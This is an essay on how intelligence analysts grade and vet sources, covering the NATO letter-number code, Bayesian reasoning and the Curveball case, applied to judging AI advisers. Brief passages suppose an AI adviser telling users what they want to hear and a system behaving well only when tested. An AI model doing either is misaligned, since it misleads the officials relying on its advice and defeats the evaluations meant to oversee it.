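# What military intelligence analysis teaches about judging sources who know more than you do

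## The problem of judging a source who knows more

Intelligence analysts turn reports, many of them secret, into judgments that a government or a military commander can act on. Much of the raw material comes from people who pass on what they know about an organisation or a country that wants to keep it hidden. The analyst did not witness what a report describes and usually cannot speak to the person who did, yet somebody must decide, partly on the basis of that report, whether to move troops. Over the better part of a century, intelligence services have developed routines for dealing with this problem, including grades for sources, background checks, tests for deception and formal ways of arguing against a favoured conclusion. These routines have a mixed record. They now matter outside intelligence work too, because people have begun to take advice from AI systems that have read far more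 than they have and that reason better on some subjects.

### How a report reaches the person who decides

Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee publicly described the British system, for example, after the Iraq war. According to its *Iraqi Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2003), a report begins when an agent meets or contacts a case officer, the Secret Intelligence Service (SIS) employee who handles that agent. The agent may have seen the thing personally, or he may be quoting a sub-source, who may be quoting another. SIS checks the information, consults experts where necessary, and issues a written report that contains what the agent provided, a view of how reliable the agent and any sub-sources are, and comments pointing to other intelligence that supports or contradicts the agent's information.

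Collectors obtain reports from sources, and analysts then judge what the reports show. Lord Butler's *Intelligence on Iraq's WMD* (2004) divides the analysts' work into two stages, analysis and assessment. In analysis, they examine the factual content of each report and assemble reports into strands, such as a weapons programme. In assessment, they have to choose between reports that do not fit the established picture, and they risk choosing whatever reinforces their earlier conclusions. The result goes to ministers through the Joint Intelligence Committee, which includes the heads of the agencies and senior officials from the policy departments.

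Some information about a source is lost each time a report is passed on. The case officer may have seen the agent hesitate before answering, but the analyst sees only the written report. The service may also disguise the agent's identity to protect him, so the analyst knows only what kind of access he has. Sometimes the collector is a foreign service that restricts access to the source, as happened with the Iraqi informant code-named Curveball. The collector knows the source and the analyst knows the subject, but neither has seen what the source claims to have seen.

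### Two ways of knowing more

Vladimir Pasechnik, a Soviet biologist, told Britain about Russian biological warfare programmes. The Intelligence and Security Committee names him, with the KGB officers Oleg Gordievsky and Vasili Mitrokhin, among the most valuable agents Britain has ever had, and adds that much of what the three reported had no confirmation from any other source. Pasechnik had an access advantage, meaning that he had seen things his evaluators could not. A British microbiologist who had spent a year in the same institute would have learned much of what he knew.

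A source with a reasoning advantage can know more than an evaluator who has the same information. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. Other mathematicians had the same axioms and published literature, but had not found a proof in more than a century and a half. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), a working guide for human readers, ran to 265 pages by its second version and still rested on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove outright. Showing evaluators more information helps when the source's advantage is access, but here they already had the whole proof and could not yet follow it.

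A spy's advantage over the analyst is mostly access. One of Butler's questions for vetting an informant is whether he has the right knowledge to understand what he claims to be reporting. Butler assumes that the source may well understand less than the analyst does, as with a driver who saw drums go onto a lorry or a clerk who copied out a page of chemistry. A superhuman AI adviser poses the opposite difficulty, because it might have read every document in a ministry, which no minister has, and might also draw conclusions from them that no official could reconstruct.

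An AI system need not be equally good at everything, though. A reader commenting on *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion*, an essay about AI advisers, observes that AI becomes superhuman where developers can supply plenty of data or feedback, as in games, mathematics and coding, and lags in philosophy and long-term strategy. If that is right, people will judge a system by its work in fields where they can check its answers, and may carry that opinion over to fields where they can't and where it is weaker.

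### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) examines a version of this problem outside intelligence work. A novice has to decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. He has no opinions in the field that he trusts enough to judge them by, and lacks the time or ability to form any. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence the novice might still use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people qualified to judge the experts (mostly credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

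The arguments are the hardest to use. Goldman calls a statement esoteric when it belongs to the field and the novice cannot tell whether it is true, and exoteric when the novice can. Most premises in an expert's argument are esoteric, and the novice cannot easily judge how strongly they support the conclusion either. He can still notice when one expert answers every objection and the other does not, and infer that the first probably knows more. Goldman considers this inference legitimate but delicate, because a well-coached witness can answer quickly and smoothly without knowing much. Smoothness is an even poorer guide with a language model, which writes fluently whether or not its answer is right.

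Anyone can count the experts on each side. What the count is worth depends on a likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose that expert X believes the claim and expert Y then turns out to believe it as well. The ratio for the two together is the ratio for X alone, multiplied by this fraction:

P(Y believes it, given that X does and it is true) ÷ P(Y believes it, given that X does and it is false)

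If Y believes whatever X believes, both probabilities equal 1, the fraction equals 1, and Y's agreement adds nothing. Goldman points out that this can happen even if Y doesn't always follow X. Y might adopt X's opinions only 40 per cent of the time, and the fraction would still be 1 as long as Y was equally likely to adopt X's true and false opinions. So the novice has to find out how Y arrived at the belief, which is much harder than counting how many people agree.

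A credential shows that a source has mastered the methods and facts that the certifying authority considers fundamental, so it is an indirect measure of agreement with that authority. A novice who relies on the credential still has to judge whether the authority deserves belief, which is the same problem he had with the source.

Goldman counts an expert's interests among the more accessible kinds of evidence. A novice can often find out who pays an expert without knowing anything about the expert's subject. He cites a 1999 comparison by Friedberg and colleagues of published studies on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those with pharmaceutical sponsors. Checking interests this way fails when a whole field shares a bias, because comparing its members won't reveal the bias.

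Goldman suggests that track record may be the best evidence of all. Novices can use it even if they can't judge an expert's answers when they are given, because they can check some of those answers later. In Goldman's terms, a statement can be esoteric at one time and exoteric at another. Few people living in 2000 could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to look up and see. A novice who sees someone get such things right repeatedly can conclude that the person has some special way of knowing, without any idea of what it is.

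Interests and track record, then, are the two kinds of evidence that a person can use without expertise in the subject, although judging a track record may take some. The person has to know how hard a past question was to tell whether answering it correctly was impressive, and how similar it was to today's question to tell whether that success is relevant. Goldman partly solves the first problem by pointing out that many questions have so many possible answers that luck is an implausible explanation for a correct one, as with the series of steps that would land a spacecraft on the moon. The novice gets less help with judging how similar two questions are, and that problem causes most of the trouble with AI.

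Goldman's novice can compare two opposing experts, but an analyst often has only one agent, and a person with an AI adviser often has only one system. Some researchers in scalable oversight, the study of how a weaker judge can supervise a more capable AI, try to provide a second expert by having two systems argue opposite sides.

### Claims that one can check, and claims that one cannot

Sometimes one can test the claim itself, so nobody has to judge the source. Alpöge released his proof as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Thomas Hales explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) that this checking goes down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann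 Hypothesis* (2026).

They applied four tests from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean. First, the formal statement has to be the real Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, where experts had vetted it. Second, the code has to compile, and dozens of people reported that it did. Third, the code has to prove exactly that statement, which two independent comparison tools confirmed. Fourth, the proof has to be valid. Several checking programs accepted it, including some from third parties and in different programming languages. They worked on an inert copy that malicious code in the original could not have reached. Rubinstein ran a separate check on university servers. All 175,187 modules compiled, the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, and an independently written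 checker found no errors in nearly 1.5 million declarations.

In intelligence terms, the people in this process tested the report without relying on its source. None of them had to trust Claude or Alpöge, or to understand the proof.

People still had to judge whether the formal statement matched the intended theorem. This was easy for the Riemann hypothesis, but it can be harder for other results. Xena gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that compiles and looks right at a glance but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and zeros satisfy the equation. Of 290 results that OpenAI published with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said it would. To be sure of the statement in a recent formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, someone would have to read around 5,600 lines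 of definitions.

Advice on strategy or policy has no equivalent of Lean. A government may want to know whether arming an ally will deter an invasion or provoke one, but nobody can write that question in a form that a machine could verify. Events will give some sort of answer only after the government has acted, and only about the option it chose. If it arms the ally and no invasion comes, the advice may have been good, or perhaps nobody was planning to invade. Such advice is an uncheckable claim, meaning one that the evaluator cannot test by any independent route before having to act on it. Whether a claim is checkable depends on timing as much as on subject. The eclipse of 2130 is uncheckable for a novice who must bet on it today with no other astronomer to ask, but the people of Santa Fe will be able to check it easily when the date arrives.

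Most real advice mixes checkable facts with guesses. The recommendation about the ally will rest partly on troop numbers and treaty texts, which an official can look up, and partly on a guess about what a foreign leader will do. Checking the facts will weed out careless advice, but it won't test the guess, which usually decides the matter. *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion* imagines AI systems that analyse policy, run simulations and warn governments away from dangerous courses, and acknowledges that everything then depends on those systems reasoning honestly and well. Developers might train inconvenient worries out of a model, or the model might tell its users what they want to hear, and the troop numbers it gives could still be correct in either case.

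### Where an AI is easier to judge than a spy

A person evaluating an AI adviser can do at least two things that a case officer cannot. One is to ask the same question thousands of times. A case officer meets a source only occasionally, and the source remembers what he said last time and notices when a question is repeated. An evaluator can ask an AI system the question in a fresh session each time, with no memory of the earlier ones, and can vary the wording, the order of the facts or the answer the questioner seems to hope for. This can show, more plainly than any series of meetings with a spy, whether the recommendation changes to suit the questioner. But a thousand identical answers are weaker evidence than they seem, because they all come from one model. By Goldman's arithmetic, a run that is bound to repeat the others' mistakes adds nothing to the count, so repetition can expose inconsistent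 answers but not errors the model makes consistently.

The evaluator can also test the system on questions with known answers. Goldman's novice has to wait for the eclipse, but an evaluator with a thousand settled questions can build a track record within a day. A spy would not submit to that much testing. The questions can even include old political crises, provided that the model has not already read how they ended. But the evaluator wants to know how the system does on questions whose answers he can't check. More testing of the same sort will not settle how far a record on checkable questions carries over to uncheckable ones, which is Goldman's problem of likeness again.

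Former intelligence officers already propose that organisations handle AI models the way an intelligence service handles its human sources. In *A Spy's Guide to Running AI*, O'Neil, Lawler and Mears recommend judging a model by its record on the specific type of task, not its general reputation, and checking after each decision whether its analysis held up. They would also treat an updated model as a new source and validate it again. This offsets some of the advantage of models being easy to test, since a provider can replace a model overnight, whereas a human agent remains the same person. Their firmest rule is that AI may collect and summarise information, but people should interpret it. This rule suits a source whose advantage is access. It is much harder to defend when the source also interprets better than the analyst does, and the handling of spies offers little precedent for that.

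## Grading the source and the report separately

Intelligence services commonly mark a report with a letter and a number, such as B2, to show readers how far to believe it. The letter grades the source, and the number grades the information. The Naval Intelligence Division of the British Admiralty developed this system, called the Admiralty code, during the Second World War, and the encyclopedia article *Intelligence source and information reliability* credits the division's director, John Godfrey. The US Army and NATO adopted the system, and NATO still uses it.

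The letter rates source reliability, or how far an evaluator can trust the source in general, based mainly on its past reporting. The number rates information credibility, or how likely a particular report is to be true, based mainly on how well it fits with independent information. *Current Approaches to Automated Information Evaluation*, by Ulicny, Matheus and colleagues, quotes the full definitions from STANAG 2022, a NATO standard, and the table paraphrases them.

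| Grade | Label | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | A tried and trusted source |
| B | Usually reliable | Successful in the past, with some doubt in particular cases |
| C | Fairly reliable | Has reported occasionally and deserves some confidence |
| D | Not usually reliable | Has reported before and was unreliable more often than not |
| E | Unreliable | Has reported before and deserves no confidence |
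| F | Reliability cannot be judged | Has never reported before |
| 1 | Confirmed by other sources | Certainly comes from a different source than the existing information |
| 2 | Probably true | Independence is uncertain, but earlier reports make it likely enough |
| 3 | Possibly true | Has little confirmation, but fits the target's known behaviour |
| 4 | Doubtful | Tends to conflict with the target's known behaviour |
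| 5 | Improbable | Contradicts earlier reports or conflicts sharply with known behaviour |
| 6 | Truth cannot be judged | Offers no basis for comparison |

NATO's 2016 doctrine keeps both scales but labels the top number "completely credible". The definitions are loose enough for two careful people to disagree. In STANAG 2022, a D source has been unreliable more often than not. JC3IEDM, a military data standard, uses nearly the same letters but defines D as below 70 per cent accurate. A source who is right 60 per cent of the time is therefore a D under JC3IEDM but gets a better grade under STANAG 2022.

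### One report, from collector to analyst

Suppose a farmer near a border tells a collector that army engineers have brought bridging equipment to his village and that the army will cross the river on Friday. The farmer has reported several times before, usually correctly, so the collector gives him a B. Under the NATO standard, each item should be graded where possible, not just the report as a whole. Nothing on file confirms or contradicts the story about the equipment, so the collector gives that item a 3. This army has never moved in spring, so the crossing gets a 4. The report reaches headquarters with the items marked B3 and B4, and an analyst who has never met the farmer has to judge from those grades how likely each item is.

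The collector is supposed to choose the letter and the number independently, because a reliable source can pass on a mistake and a habitual liar sometimes tells the truth. This also prevents double counting. If the collector lowered the farmer's letter because a spring crossing seemed odd, the analyst would see both the poor letter and the 4, and would count the same oddity against the report twice. If the collector raised the number because the farmer is usually right, the analyst would count the farmer's good record twice.

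Even a conscientious collector can only compare a report with the other reports he has seen. Ulicny and colleagues point out that intelligence officers in different districts have different reports on file, so they may give the same item different numbers, and a superior then has to reconcile them.

### New sources and new information

A source's first report always gets an F, however good his access. If nobody has reported on the subject before, it also gets a 6. F6 means only that the collector had no basis for an opinion. It isn't meant as a low grade, but it doesn't help an analyst who has to act on the report.

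Ulicny and colleagues think the rule for new sources is unreasonable because it treats them all as equally suspicious, when people are usually comfortable estimating a new source's reliability indirectly. There is more reason to trust an engineer recommended by a trusted colleague than an anonymous caller, yet both start at F. The rule did little harm when a service dealt with a small, stable group of agents. In Afghanistan, however, analysts were encouraged to read patrol debriefs, minutes of meetings with tribal elders and translated radio broadcasts, and many of those sources were new to them. Ulicny and colleagues write that if every report is graded F6, analysts can't infer anything.

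Surprising information gets worse grades than information that is merely new. A report that an army is about to do something it has never done conflicts with that army's established behaviour, so the definitions call for a 4 or a 5. Daniel Irwin and David Mandel (2019), who study intelligence analysis, give the example of Korea in 1950, where low grades hid warnings that proved true. The case shows that this can happen, but not how often. Most reports of unprecedented events are presumably false, so to weigh the danger one would also need to know how many false warnings the same low grades had correctly held back.

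### How people use the grades

Baker, McKendry and Mace (1968) examined the grades on reports from a US Army field exercise. Fewer than half of the reports had grades. Of the grades given, 87 per cent were one of the six matching pairs (A1, B2, C3, D4, E5 and F6), 80 per cent were A1 or B2, and 74 per cent were B2. An analyst who saw a B2 therefore learned very little from it.

Irwin and Mandel suggest that B2 is an "accountability sweet spot" because it makes a report look valuable without making the collector look overconfident. Some of the matching could be more innocent, because when a collector knows nothing about a claim except who made it, the source's record is the best guide to whether it is true. Reports from a B source should therefore tend to get 2s. That would explain matching pairs, but hardly so many B2s, unless almost all the sources in the exercise were good. In a follow-up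 by Baker and Mace, officers on an intelligence course gave a different number from their instructors about half the time, but a different letter much less often. A flow chart of simple questions did not improve their grading.

In *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, Samet (1975) studied the people who read the grades. Thirty-seven US Army captains, near the end of a course for intelligence officers, did a set of exercises twice, two weeks apart. Another 12 attended both sessions, but Samet dropped them because some of their answers were incoherent, so the results probably make the grading code look better than it is.

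In one exercise, the captains knew that the enemy would attack one of two camps, and they had one report pointing to each. One report always had the better letter and the other the better number, as with A3 against C1. The captains chose the report with the better number 72 per cent of the time in the first session and 78 per cent in the second. In another exercise, Samet gave them half of a grade and asked how likely each value of the missing half was. Ten captains treated the halves as unrelated, in line with the Army manual's instructions for using the scales. The other 27 expected the halves to match. When Samet asked directly, 24 of the 37 said they could not truly make the two judgments independently.

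The captains also put a probability on each combination. On average they gave an A1 report a 96 per cent chance of being true and an E5 report 14 per cent. They gave confirmed information from an unreliable source (E1) 75 per cent, and improbable information from a completely reliable one (A5) 38 per cent. They would have given the farmer's claim about the bridging equipment 67 per cent and his claim about the Friday crossing 48 per cent.

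The captains' individual answers varied widely around those averages. They ranked the combinations in much the same order, but their highest and lowest answers for any one combination were 45 percentage points apart on average. Some took "fairly reliable" on its own to mean 40 per cent and others 80, and the answers for "possibly true" had the same spread. Each captain was fairly consistent from one session to the next, so an analyst who worked with one collector for years might learn what that collector meant by a C, but an analyst who reads grades from dozens of strangers can't.

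Mandel and colleagues (2023) asked whether people have more trouble with a grade when its letter and number conflict. Across two small experiments, 57 intelligence analysts saw the same grades twice and estimated each time how likely the information was to be accurate. Their two estimates were closer for A1 or E5 than for A5 or E1, so the conflict seemed to make people's judgments less consistent.

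A larger pair of experiments did not support that finding. In the first, 74 analysts, 52 from Canada and 22 from Britain, each judged six grades without seeing any reports. They rated how accurate and informative information with each grade would be and how likely they would be to use it, then did so again later in the session. Their answers changed least when the letter and number differed moderately, as in A3 or C1, and most when the two matched. In the second experiment, the answers of 175 members of the public also changed least for moderate mismatches, but the difference from matching grades could have been due to chance.

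Much of the reversal is due to scoring. The measure that Mandel and colleagues had used tends to show less error when both answers lie near one end of the scale, which is where people put A1 and E5. The new experiments used a measure that mildly penalises such answers. Under that measure, the apparent advantage of matching grades also disappeared from the data on the 57 earlier analysts, though the new measure may be slightly biased against matching grades. A fairer comparison is between C3, which matches, and A5 and E1, which don't, because answers to all three should fall around the middle of the scale. The earlier analysts were more consistent on C3 than on either of the others, but only the difference from E1 was statistically significant. It therefore remains unclear whether mismatched grades confuse people.

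The two groups used the grades in much the same way, which is perhaps more troubling, since services teach this system to their staff. When judging accuracy, both mostly gave the letter and the number about equal weight. Samet's captains had relied heavily on the number, possibly because they had a particular attack to think about.

### From two grades to one probability

An analyst who receives a B3 still has to decide how far to believe it, and the code contains no rule for combining the two halves. The philosopher Aviezer Tucker argues in *From Unreliable Sources* that this is a basic fault, and describes what is missing in terms of Bayes' theorem. The theorem needs a prior probability, meaning how likely the claim was before the report arrived. It also needs to know how likely the source was to make the report if the claim is true. Tucker equates the first with credibility and the second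 with reliability. The probability after the report is then:

P(true, given the report) = P(report, given true) × P(true) ÷ P(report)

The last term is the overall chance that the source would make this report, whether or not the claim is true. The code gives rough versions of the first two terms but does not combine them.

In the farmer's case, suppose the analyst thought a Friday crossing 10 per cent likely before hearing the report. Suppose also that the farmer would report a crossing 80 per cent of the time if one were coming and 10 per cent of the time if none were. In 100 such situations, the army would cross in 10, and the farmer would report 8 of those crossings. It would stay put in the other 90, and he would wrongly report a crossing in 9. Of those 17 reports, 8 would be true, so the report raises the probability of a crossing from 10 per cent to 8 ÷ 17, or about 47 per cent.

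The report has a likelihood ratio of 8 (80 per cent divided by 10 per cent), so it raises the probability of a crossing from 10 per cent to about 47 per cent. If the analyst had started at 50 per cent, the same report from the same farmer would have raised it to 89 per cent. The farmer's B grade cannot show this difference, because the starting probability depends on the question being asked.

Tucker finds that analysts have relied too much on trusted sources in some cases and too much on their own prior beliefs in others. Before the Iraq war, analysts believed trusted sources about mobile weapons laboratories without asking how plausible such laboratories were to begin with. In 1973, Israeli analysts held to what they already thought and ignored human sources who warned that Egypt planned to attack.

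The translation into Bayesian terms doesn't quite fit how services assign letters. NATO bases its letters on how often a source's past reports proved true, which is the probability of the claim given the report. Bayes' theorem requires the probability of the report given the claim. The farmer's reports would prove true 89 per cent of the time on questions with even odds, but only 47 per cent of the time on questions like the crossing, so he could earn a better or worse letter depending on which questions the collector asked. Tucker quotes Mandel and Philip Tetlock, who warn that one analyst may take reliability to mean the probability of the claim given the report, and another the probability of the report given the claim.

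Tucker also doubts that a service can work out most letters from a track record, since few agents report often enough on one topic for the percentage to mean much. If an agent passes on hearsay from a sub-source who preserves half of the original information, and the agent preserves nine tenths of what he hears, the report preserves 0.5 × 0.9, or 45 per cent. A letter that describes only the agent would make the report look twice as good as it is.

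Irwin and Mandel would replace the grades with numerical probabilities, because readers interpret "usually reliable" differently but 70 per cent means the same to the collector and the analyst. A probability would also show whether a B3 is better or worse than a C2, which the two-part code leaves unclear. In 1975 Samet recommended a single figure that takes in everything the collector knows about a report, including its source. Services would still keep a separate record for each source to help them decide whom to ask next. Numbers also make it possible to check the graders, because about 70 per cent of the reports a collector marks at 70 per cent should turn out to be true. Samet expected "formidable problems" in getting people to produce figures that pass this test.

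A single probability also brings back the double counting that separate grades were supposed to prevent. The collector's 70 per cent already reflects whatever he knew beforehand. If the analyst then adjusts it using files the collector had also read, those files count twice. A collector who sent the likelihood ratio instead would leave the prior to the analyst. But he would have to estimate how often his source makes such reports when they are false, and with a spy he can do little more than guess. The rules for combining several reports raise further difficulties, mainly over whether the reports are independent.

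### Grading an AI system

Evaluators can test an AI system far more than they can test any human agent, so they can give it a separate letter grade for each subject. Samet suggested doing this for human sources who report often, because they might be good on one kind of information and poor on another. Questions within a subject also differ in difficulty. Ulicny and colleagues compare a source who correctly reports that "Mr. X is in the café" with one who correctly reports that an army is preparing to invade. If those are their only reports, the two have equally good records. An AI system's record can mislead in the same way if its test questions were all easy.

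Testing can also supply the two figures that the farmer's collector had to guess. An evaluator could give the system the facts of 200 past border crises it has never read about, half of which ended in an invasion, and ask what happened next in each. If the system predicts an invasion in 80 of the 100 cases where one followed and in 10 of the 100 where none did, its prediction of an invasion has a likelihood ratio of 8. When the system predicts an invasion in a new crisis, the evaluator can then multiply the prior odds of one by 8. Finding 200 crises that a modern system has not read about would be hard, and the result would mislead if the system behaved well only when tested.

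A single accuracy figure does not show how consistently a system answers each question. Suppose an evaluator puts 100 questions to two systems, five times each in different wordings, and both answer correctly 90 per cent of the time. The first system always gets the same ten questions wrong, while the second gets any question wrong one time in ten, at random. They look equally good on a single try, but the first is right all five times on 90 questions and the second on only about 59 (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59).

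An evaluator should therefore grade single-try accuracy and consistency separately. An official who asks one question needs to know how often a single answer is right, while an agency that lets a system handle thousands of slightly different cases needs to know how often a small change produces a wrong answer. The evaluator should also check where the errors fall. If the first system's ten failures all involve reading maps, it deserves a lower letter for maps and a higher one for everything else.

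All of these grades depend on the grader knowing the right answers. Suppose an examiner marks a model's answer to a long physics calculation wrong because it differs from the official solution. If the mistake is in the official solution, the model loses marks for a correct answer. Physicists can settle such a dispute by rechecking the calculation, but an official who grades an AI's reading of a foreign leader against the ministry's own view has no calculation to recheck.

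The number is even harder to carry over than the letter. An analyst applying the NATO definitions literally would give that physics answer a 5, because it contradicts the existing solution. The farmer had never seen the files, so a conflict with them was at least separate evidence against his report. An AI adviser may have read every file the analyst has and already taken them into account in its conclusion. Marking its advice down for disagreeing with the files is fair if it weighed them badly, but counts the same files twice if it weighed them properly. An analyst who cannot follow the reasoning cannot tell which it did.

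## Vetting a source the evaluator cannot reach

The letter in a grade such as B2 is only as good as the earlier work of checking the source, which intelligence officers call source validation, or vetting. For the farmer who reported the bridging equipment, they have to establish five things: whether he is the man he says he is, whether he has the access he claims (which for him means living where he could have seen the engineers arrive), what he wants in return, whether he has been right before, and whether he is under hostile control, with the army across the river telling him what to pass on.

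Collectors answer these questions mostly by looking outside the reports. They can ask the neighbours, find out whom the farmer meets, or ask him something they already know. An analyst at headquarters has only the text. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* of Iraq (2005), by a panel President George W. Bush appointed, says an analyst can use the text to judge whether the source's statements agree with one another, whether they are technically plausible, and whether a person with the access he claims could have known them. The analyst can say that somebody living in that village might well have seen a bridge, but not that the farmer lives there, so a well-invented story could pass all three tests.

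### Curveball's reports

The Iraqi whom American officials later code-named Curveball asked for asylum in Munich in November 1999. *The Record on Curveball* (Prados, 2007) recounts that he told Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, about secret Iraqi weapons plants. He said he was a chemical engineer who had helped design mobile factories, built on trailers, that made biological weapons and evaded United Nations inspectors. The Germans questioned him and passed the results to the Defense HUMINT Service, the branch of the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) that collects intelligence from human sources. The service sent out almost 100 reports between January 2000 and September 2001. Curveball spoke in English and Arabic, the Germans recorded his statements in German, and the DIA translated those records into English.

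The BND would not let the Americans question Curveball, saying that he refused to speak to Americans and did not know English. The WMD Commission accepted that this made vetting harder, but noted that the CIA's Directorate of Operations, which runs the agency's spies, routinely assesses sources it cannot meet. The Defense HUMINT Service did not try to assess him. Its officials told the Commission that they were merely a "conduit" and that validation was the analysts' job. They considered the source valid if the analysts believed the reports. *CURVEBALL Background* (2005), a memo by the Defense Intelligence Agency's director, describes the agency's role in similarly modest terms, as sending questions to the BND and publishing the answers.

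This arrangement left the vetting to people who could read Curveball's reports but could not investigate him. Analysts at WINPAC, the CIA's centre for weapons analysis, compared his first reports with older intelligence and found them plausible. They had some reason to, because American agencies had badly underestimated Iraq's biological weapons before the 1991 Gulf War. In 1995, when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected, Iraq admitted making more than 30,000 litres of biological agent. Curveball said that the mobile programme began that same year, and a government that had hidden so much from inspectors might well have made the rest of its programme mobile.

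### Warnings from 2000 to 2002

One American did meet Curveball before the war. Curveball claimed to have been present at an accident that killed several of his co-workers, and in May 2000 a Defense Department officer on loan to the CIA went to see whether he showed signs of exposure to a biological agent or of vaccination against one. The test was sensible because antibodies would be evidence that didn't depend on Curveball's word. The result was inconclusive, but the officer noticed that Curveball had a terrible hangover and spoke excellent English. The hangover might mean little, but the English showed that one of the BND's reasons for refusing access was untrue.

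By early 2001 the BND was reporting that Curveball was "out of control" and that it could not find him. In April 2002 another foreign service that received his reports told the CIA it was inclined to believe much of what he said, because his technical descriptions were so detailed. But it had also found inconsistencies, doubted he was wholly reliable and thought some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators. Both services officially continued to support his reporting.

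The most specific warning came in 2001, when two foreign services compared Curveball's account of one site with overhead imagery and saw a wall across the path that he said the trailers used. WINPAC's analysts knew about the wall but set it aside because they could not reconcile it with the rest of his story. They also speculated that the Iraqis had put up a temporary wall to fool American satellites. They reasoned the same way about the whole programme. A CIA memorandum for a senior policymaker contained the remark that "years of fruitless searches by UNSCOM [the UN inspectors] indicate they are well hidden".

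Iraq did deceive inspectors, so it could have built a false wall. But the wall should still have made the analysts less confident in Curveball's story. Suppose Iraq would have disguised a real site with a false wall one time in twenty, and that someone inventing the trailers would get the layout this badly wrong one time in four. The wall would then be five times as likely if Curveball was lying as if he was telling the truth. The analysts could have kept believing him with less confidence. Instead, they seem to have dismissed the evidence altogether because Iraq might have been deceiving them.

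### The supposed corroborating sources

Three other people had each provided one report on mobile facilities, and analysts took these reports as support for Curveball. The reports had problems of their own, whether or not they were independent.

One was another asylum seeker, who said in June 2001 that Iraq had transportable plants and directly contradicted himself in October 2003. The Defense HUMINT Service never recalled or corrected his original report. Another was associated with the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group. The CIA and a foreign service judged him a fabricator soon after his first debriefing in February 2002, and in May the Defense HUMINT Service issued a notice to that effect. But it did not recall his report or attach the notice to it, so an analyst who found the report had to remember the notice and realise that both concerned the same man. By July analysts were using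 his information again. It went into that October's National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), the formal joint judgment of the US agencies, and into Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech to the UN Security Council the following February. A Defense HUMINT official who knew about the notice attended the meetings that prepared the speech, but did not realise whose information the others were discussing.

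The remaining source described fermentation units on trucks and railway cars. American agencies never learned who had given him his information, because the foreign service that passed it on feared leaks.

### The argument of December 2002

In the autumn of 2002 the CIA's operations officers again pressed the Germans for access to Curveball. Tyler Drumheller, who headed the directorate's European division, had lunch with a BND representative. By his account, the German told him that Curveball was "crazy", had had a nervous breakdown and might be a fabricator, and that the BND would deny all this if anyone asked publicly. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, later wrote that the representative denied having used the word fabricator and remembered warning only that Curveball was a single source whom nobody could verify. Prados reports both accounts, and even the milder one should have worried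 anyone relying on Curveball. Drumheller passed on what he had heard but thought it "no big deal", because he assumed the case for Iraqi biological weapons had plenty of other support.

On 19 December an assistant to John McLaughlin, the CIA's deputy director, called a meeting to settle the agency's view of Curveball. Margaret Henoch, who worked under Drumheller, argued that nobody had vetted him properly and that the agency should not rely on him. His reporting had improved markedly over time, then fell off after he received the equivalent of a green card. A WINPAC analyst replied that Curveball's information was detailed, technically accurate and confirmed by another source. Henoch answered that the confirmation showed only that he had been to the place he described, not that anyone made weapons there, and that he could have picked up some of his knowledge from published material. The analyst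 doubted that Henoch knew the reports well enough to judge.

Henoch was talking about the man and the analyst about the reports, so neither could say much in reply to the other. The assistant regarded the analyst as the master of the case, and the analyst seems to have won. Henoch then took her doubts to James Pavitt, the head of operations. By her account, he told her she was not qualified to judge Curveball and that analysts should do it. Pavitt did not remember the meeting, but he told the WMD Commission he would have agreed that the decision belonged to the analysts, so the CIA's own collectors had in effect adopted the DIA's rule.

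The assistant wrote up the case for Curveball the next day. He listed the reporting's technical detail, imagery of buildings that Curveball had described, Iraqi documents about mobile fermentation that UN inspectors had found, and a report from another émigré. He added that American contractors had confirmed or replicated the design, and wrote in brackets, "it works". Further down, he mentioned that the Germans still refused access and might be lowering their opinion of the source.

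Leitenberg (2006), in *Further Information Regarding US Government Attribution of a Mobile Biological Production Capacity*, concluded that graphic artists at Battelle, a research contractor, had apparently drawn the vehicles for the CIA. Nobody seems to have built a mock-up or grown even a harmless substitute for a biological agent. The artists apparently worked from what CIA staff and the contractor thought such vehicles would need, not from detailed descriptions by Curveball. If Leitenberg is right, the CIA tested its own idea of a mobile laboratory and counted the result as support for Curveball, who claimed to have seen one.

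McLaughlin remembered the drawings as stronger evidence. In a 2005 statement on the Federation of American Scientists website, he recalled hearing that Curveball had produced close to a hundred reports, many of them highly technical, and that an independent laboratory had assessed his processes as "workable engineering designs". He also recalled that four intelligence services had met in 2001 and judged the reporting credible. He denied that anyone had made the doubts clear to him, but Drumheller said he had told McLaughlin about them in person. The Commission was confident that some doubts had reached McLaughlin, but not that he had heard them in full.

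On 27 January 2003 the CIA's station in Germany cabled that nobody had been able to verify Curveball's information, and urged headquarters to think very hard before using it. Powell used it nine days later in his speech to the Security Council. He had spent days trying to remove doubtful material from it, but the Commission found no sign that anyone had told him about the doubts.

### How the story collapsed

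After the invasion, investigators could check Curveball's life as well as his reports. His former supervisors, friends and relatives said his office had fired him in 1995, the year he said it had begun the secret programme. The men he had named as its designers did not know who he was. He had described an accident in 1998 that killed 12 workers, but travel records the CIA obtained in January 2004 showed he was out of Iraq at the time. In March 2004 the Germans finally let the CIA question him. The interviewers showed him the imagery of the six-foot wall, and he could not or would not explain it. The CIA formally declared his reporting fabricated and recalled it in May 2004, more than a year after the war began.

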